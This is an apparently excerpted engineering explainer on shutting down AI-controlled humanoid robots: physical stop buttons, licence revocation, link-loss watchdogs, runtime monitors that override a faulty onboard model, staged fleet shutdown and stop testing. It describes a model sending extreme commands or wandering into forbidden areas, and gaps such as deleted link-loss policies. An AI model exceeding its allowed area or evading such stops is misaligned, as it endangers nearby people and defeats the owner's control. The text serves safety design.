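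A red button on the robot's body can interrupt the sequence at any point. It connects directly to the safety controller and needs no licence, network or model. When somebody presses it, the robot skips setting down the box, stops, kneels and loses motor power within 6.5 seconds, or sooner if the original sequence would have ended sooner. If the arms are pressing on a person, 6.5 seconds is too long, so the button should also limit the arms' force immediately, even if the box slips.

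Spot's physical button is simpler. According to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, it sits at the rear of the body and cuts power to the motors. The software stop can either cut power immediately or first let the robot stop and sit down, which Boston Dynamics calls SETTLE_THEN_CUT. A humanoid has further to fall, so its physical button needs to let the robot settle first more than Spot's does.

### The same robot with its network down

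If the link has failed, the revocation message never arrives. The robot knows only that the server has gone silent. After half a second of silence, it could slow to 250 mm/s, the reduced speed from the industrial robot standard, and keep working until its licence expires. In the worst case, the owner revokes the licence just after the robot has renewed it, and the robot travels

0.5 s × 1 m/s + 29.5 s × 0.25 m/s ≈ 7.9 m

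before the shutdown sequence begins, ignoring the moment it takes to slow down. At full speed it would have travelled 30 m. An ordinary outage of less than 15 seconds merely slows the robot down, since it always has at least that long left on its licence when contact is lost.

This works only if somebody has configured the response to a lost link and left it in place. Boston Dynamics' Spot can operate without such a policy. A program can also tie a policy to its lease, the token that shows which program controls the robot, and Spot deletes that policy when it issues a newer lease. A technician who takes over the robot from another tablet may therefore accidentally remove its response to a lost link.

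The time limit can also be far too long. Boston Dynamics allows up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours, for one type of stop client. An owner should check the configured value, because a watchdog listed as a feature may not trip in time.

### When the onboard model is faulty

Suppose the model begins to send extreme joint commands just as the owner revokes the licence. Waiting half a second to hand over would be dangerous, so the monitor should check every command for invalid numbers and excessive speed, and predict whether the robot will still be able to stop. If the model issues 50 commands a second, the monitor can reject the first bad one and hand over within about 20 milliseconds.

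The fallback can't depend on anything the model supplies. If the model was also detecting people, the safety controller needs its own sensor to detect them. Sharif favours an array of different low-cost sensors over expensive safety-rated parts, if engineers validate the whole array. To set down the box without the model's view of the floor, the robot can lower it slowly until the load on its arms falls from 98 newtons toward zero, which shows that something is supporting the box. A force sensor can't distinguish the floor from a person's foot, so the person detector has to confirm that the area is clear.

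If the model has its own computer, the safety controller can cut that computer's power as soon as the fallback controls the motors. If the fallback shares the computer, the model has to keep running, with its commands disconnected from the motors, until the robot is on its knees.

Some faults don't cross any physical limit, so a monitor of speed and balance can't detect them. For example, a model might steadily carry boxes to the wrong side of the warehouse, or into an area where it shouldn't go. The owner has to notice and revoke the licence. But revocation is far too slow when a robot is about to fall on someone, so a design needs both the monitor and revocation.

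### Revoking a whole fleet

One command to a hundred such robots would make them all put their boxes on the floor and kneel in the aisles, perhaps in front of the fire exits. The Wuhan robotaxi outage showed how much trouble stopped machines can cause when they block the way.

Even rare failures become likely at this scale. If 3.6% of stops fail, the rate for the G1's stopping controller in simulation, the chance that at least one of a hundred robots falls is

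1 − 0.964¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

Ordinary warehouse walking should be easier than the varied movements in that simulation, so the true rate may be much lower. But the calculation assumes that the robots fail independently, and robots with the same software often won't. If the fallback contains a bug that appears only when a licence has expired, all hundred robots may fall at the same time. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear power plants, where the main worry is a software fault in every identical copy, and the usual defence is to use different designs. A second copy of the same program wouldn't help, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about duplicated systems in general.

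Unless the whole fleet is dangerous, the owner can withdraw permission for new tasks from every robot at once but shut the robots down in groups. If ten robots start shutting down every 20 seconds, the first group finishes within 16 seconds, so staff can see whether it worked before the next group begins. The last group finishes after 196 seconds. If an attacker controls the fleet, that is too long, and the owner has to shut down every robot at once and accept the blocked aisles and the risk of a shared fault.

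### Stopping too readily or too late

A needless stop can be expensive. In May 2017, the launch company Rocket Lab ended the first test flight of its Electron rocket four minutes after liftoff because ground equipment had lost contact with it. The rocket was on course for orbit. A review of more than 25,000 data channels found that a contractor had misconfigured the equipment that received the rocket's signals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). The officials followed a reasonable procedure, since they couldn't see where the rocket was going. More sensitive equipment would not have prevented the fault.

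A robot that receives an alarm faces the same choice. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, M the harm from ignoring a real one, and F the harm from a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F/(F + M).

The threshold depends on how the robot stops. If M is 1,000 units of harm and slowing down does 1 unit, the robot should slow whenever the alarm has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. The threshold rises to about 1% if setting down the box and kneeling does 10 units of harm, and to 23% if cutting the power of a standing humanoid does 300. The units are invented, but they show why a staged shutdown is better than a single switch: the robot can slow down on weak evidence and cut power only when the evidence is strong.

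False alarms also take up more staff time in a large fleet, since resetting a hundred robots by hand may take well over an hour. If this happens often, staff may lengthen the timeout or switch it off. A robot that only slows down during a short gap in the signal doesn't need a reset.

### Testing the stop

EASA's rules for drones are a useful template because they require tests of the complete chain. The manufacturer first triggers the termination system at least ten times on a bench, then at least ten times on the drone. Flight tests follow, at different heights and distances from the transmitter. Finally, the manufacturer activates the system as many times as it expects the system to operate over its lifetime, including routine checks. If any test fails, the manufacturer has to find the cause and start again from the bench tests.

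In the flight tests, the drone can record the signal to cut the motors but keep them running, so it doesn't crash. A standing humanoid can likewise record the signal for the last step of its shutdown without carrying it out. When engineers want to test an actual power cut, a support frame can catch the humanoid.

The robot also needs tests for failures that drones don't have. The table gives a possible set, again as design reasoning.

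| Test | How to run it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Link loss | Switch off the wireless access point at random moments, then repeat with long delays and with messages blocked in one direction | The robot slows, and starts the sequence when the licence expires |
| Expired certificate | Install expired certificates, and set the robot's clock wrong | The robot refuses new work but can still set down its load and obey the red button |
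| Loaded and unloaded trials | Stop with no box, with a centred 10 kg box and with an off-centre one | The robot stays upright and keeps hold of the box until it is on the floor |
| Local stop | Press the red button during every step | Motor power goes within the time limit |
| Change of operator | Take over from a second tablet, then cut the link | The link-loss response still works |

A robot that stops well with empty hands may not do so with a load. If the humanoid holds the 10 kg box 0.4 m in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by

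(10 × 0.4)/(70 + 10) = 0.05 m.

The robot has to lean back to compensate for those 5 cm, and when it lets go of the box, it is suddenly leaning too far. A test without a box would not reveal this.

Ten successful trials are weak evidence that a stop is reliable, because one that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten in a row about once in twenty attempts. EASA combines its tests with a design checklist for separating the parts, and credits a system that passes both only with a failure rate below 1 in 100 per flight hour. For the robot, engineers could combine three triggers (link loss, an expired certificate and a revocation) with four activities (standing, walking, turning and bending) and the three load conditions. Repeating each combination ten times would take 360 trials, or 12 hours at two minutes each. If none fails, they can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below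 about 0.8% for that mix of conditions. They would still know little about any single combination, so they should repeat the hardest ones more often.

EASA also requires a ground check before the first flight of the day, to catch a termination system that has failed unnoticed since its last use. A warehouse could similarly run the shutdown sequence once on every robot at the start of a shift, with an empty box. With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to verify the monitor and fallback again when the model is updated, as long as the robot stays within the conditions the monitor and fallback cover. They do have to verify them again for a new gripper or a heavier box, because either one affects whether the fallback can stop the robot.
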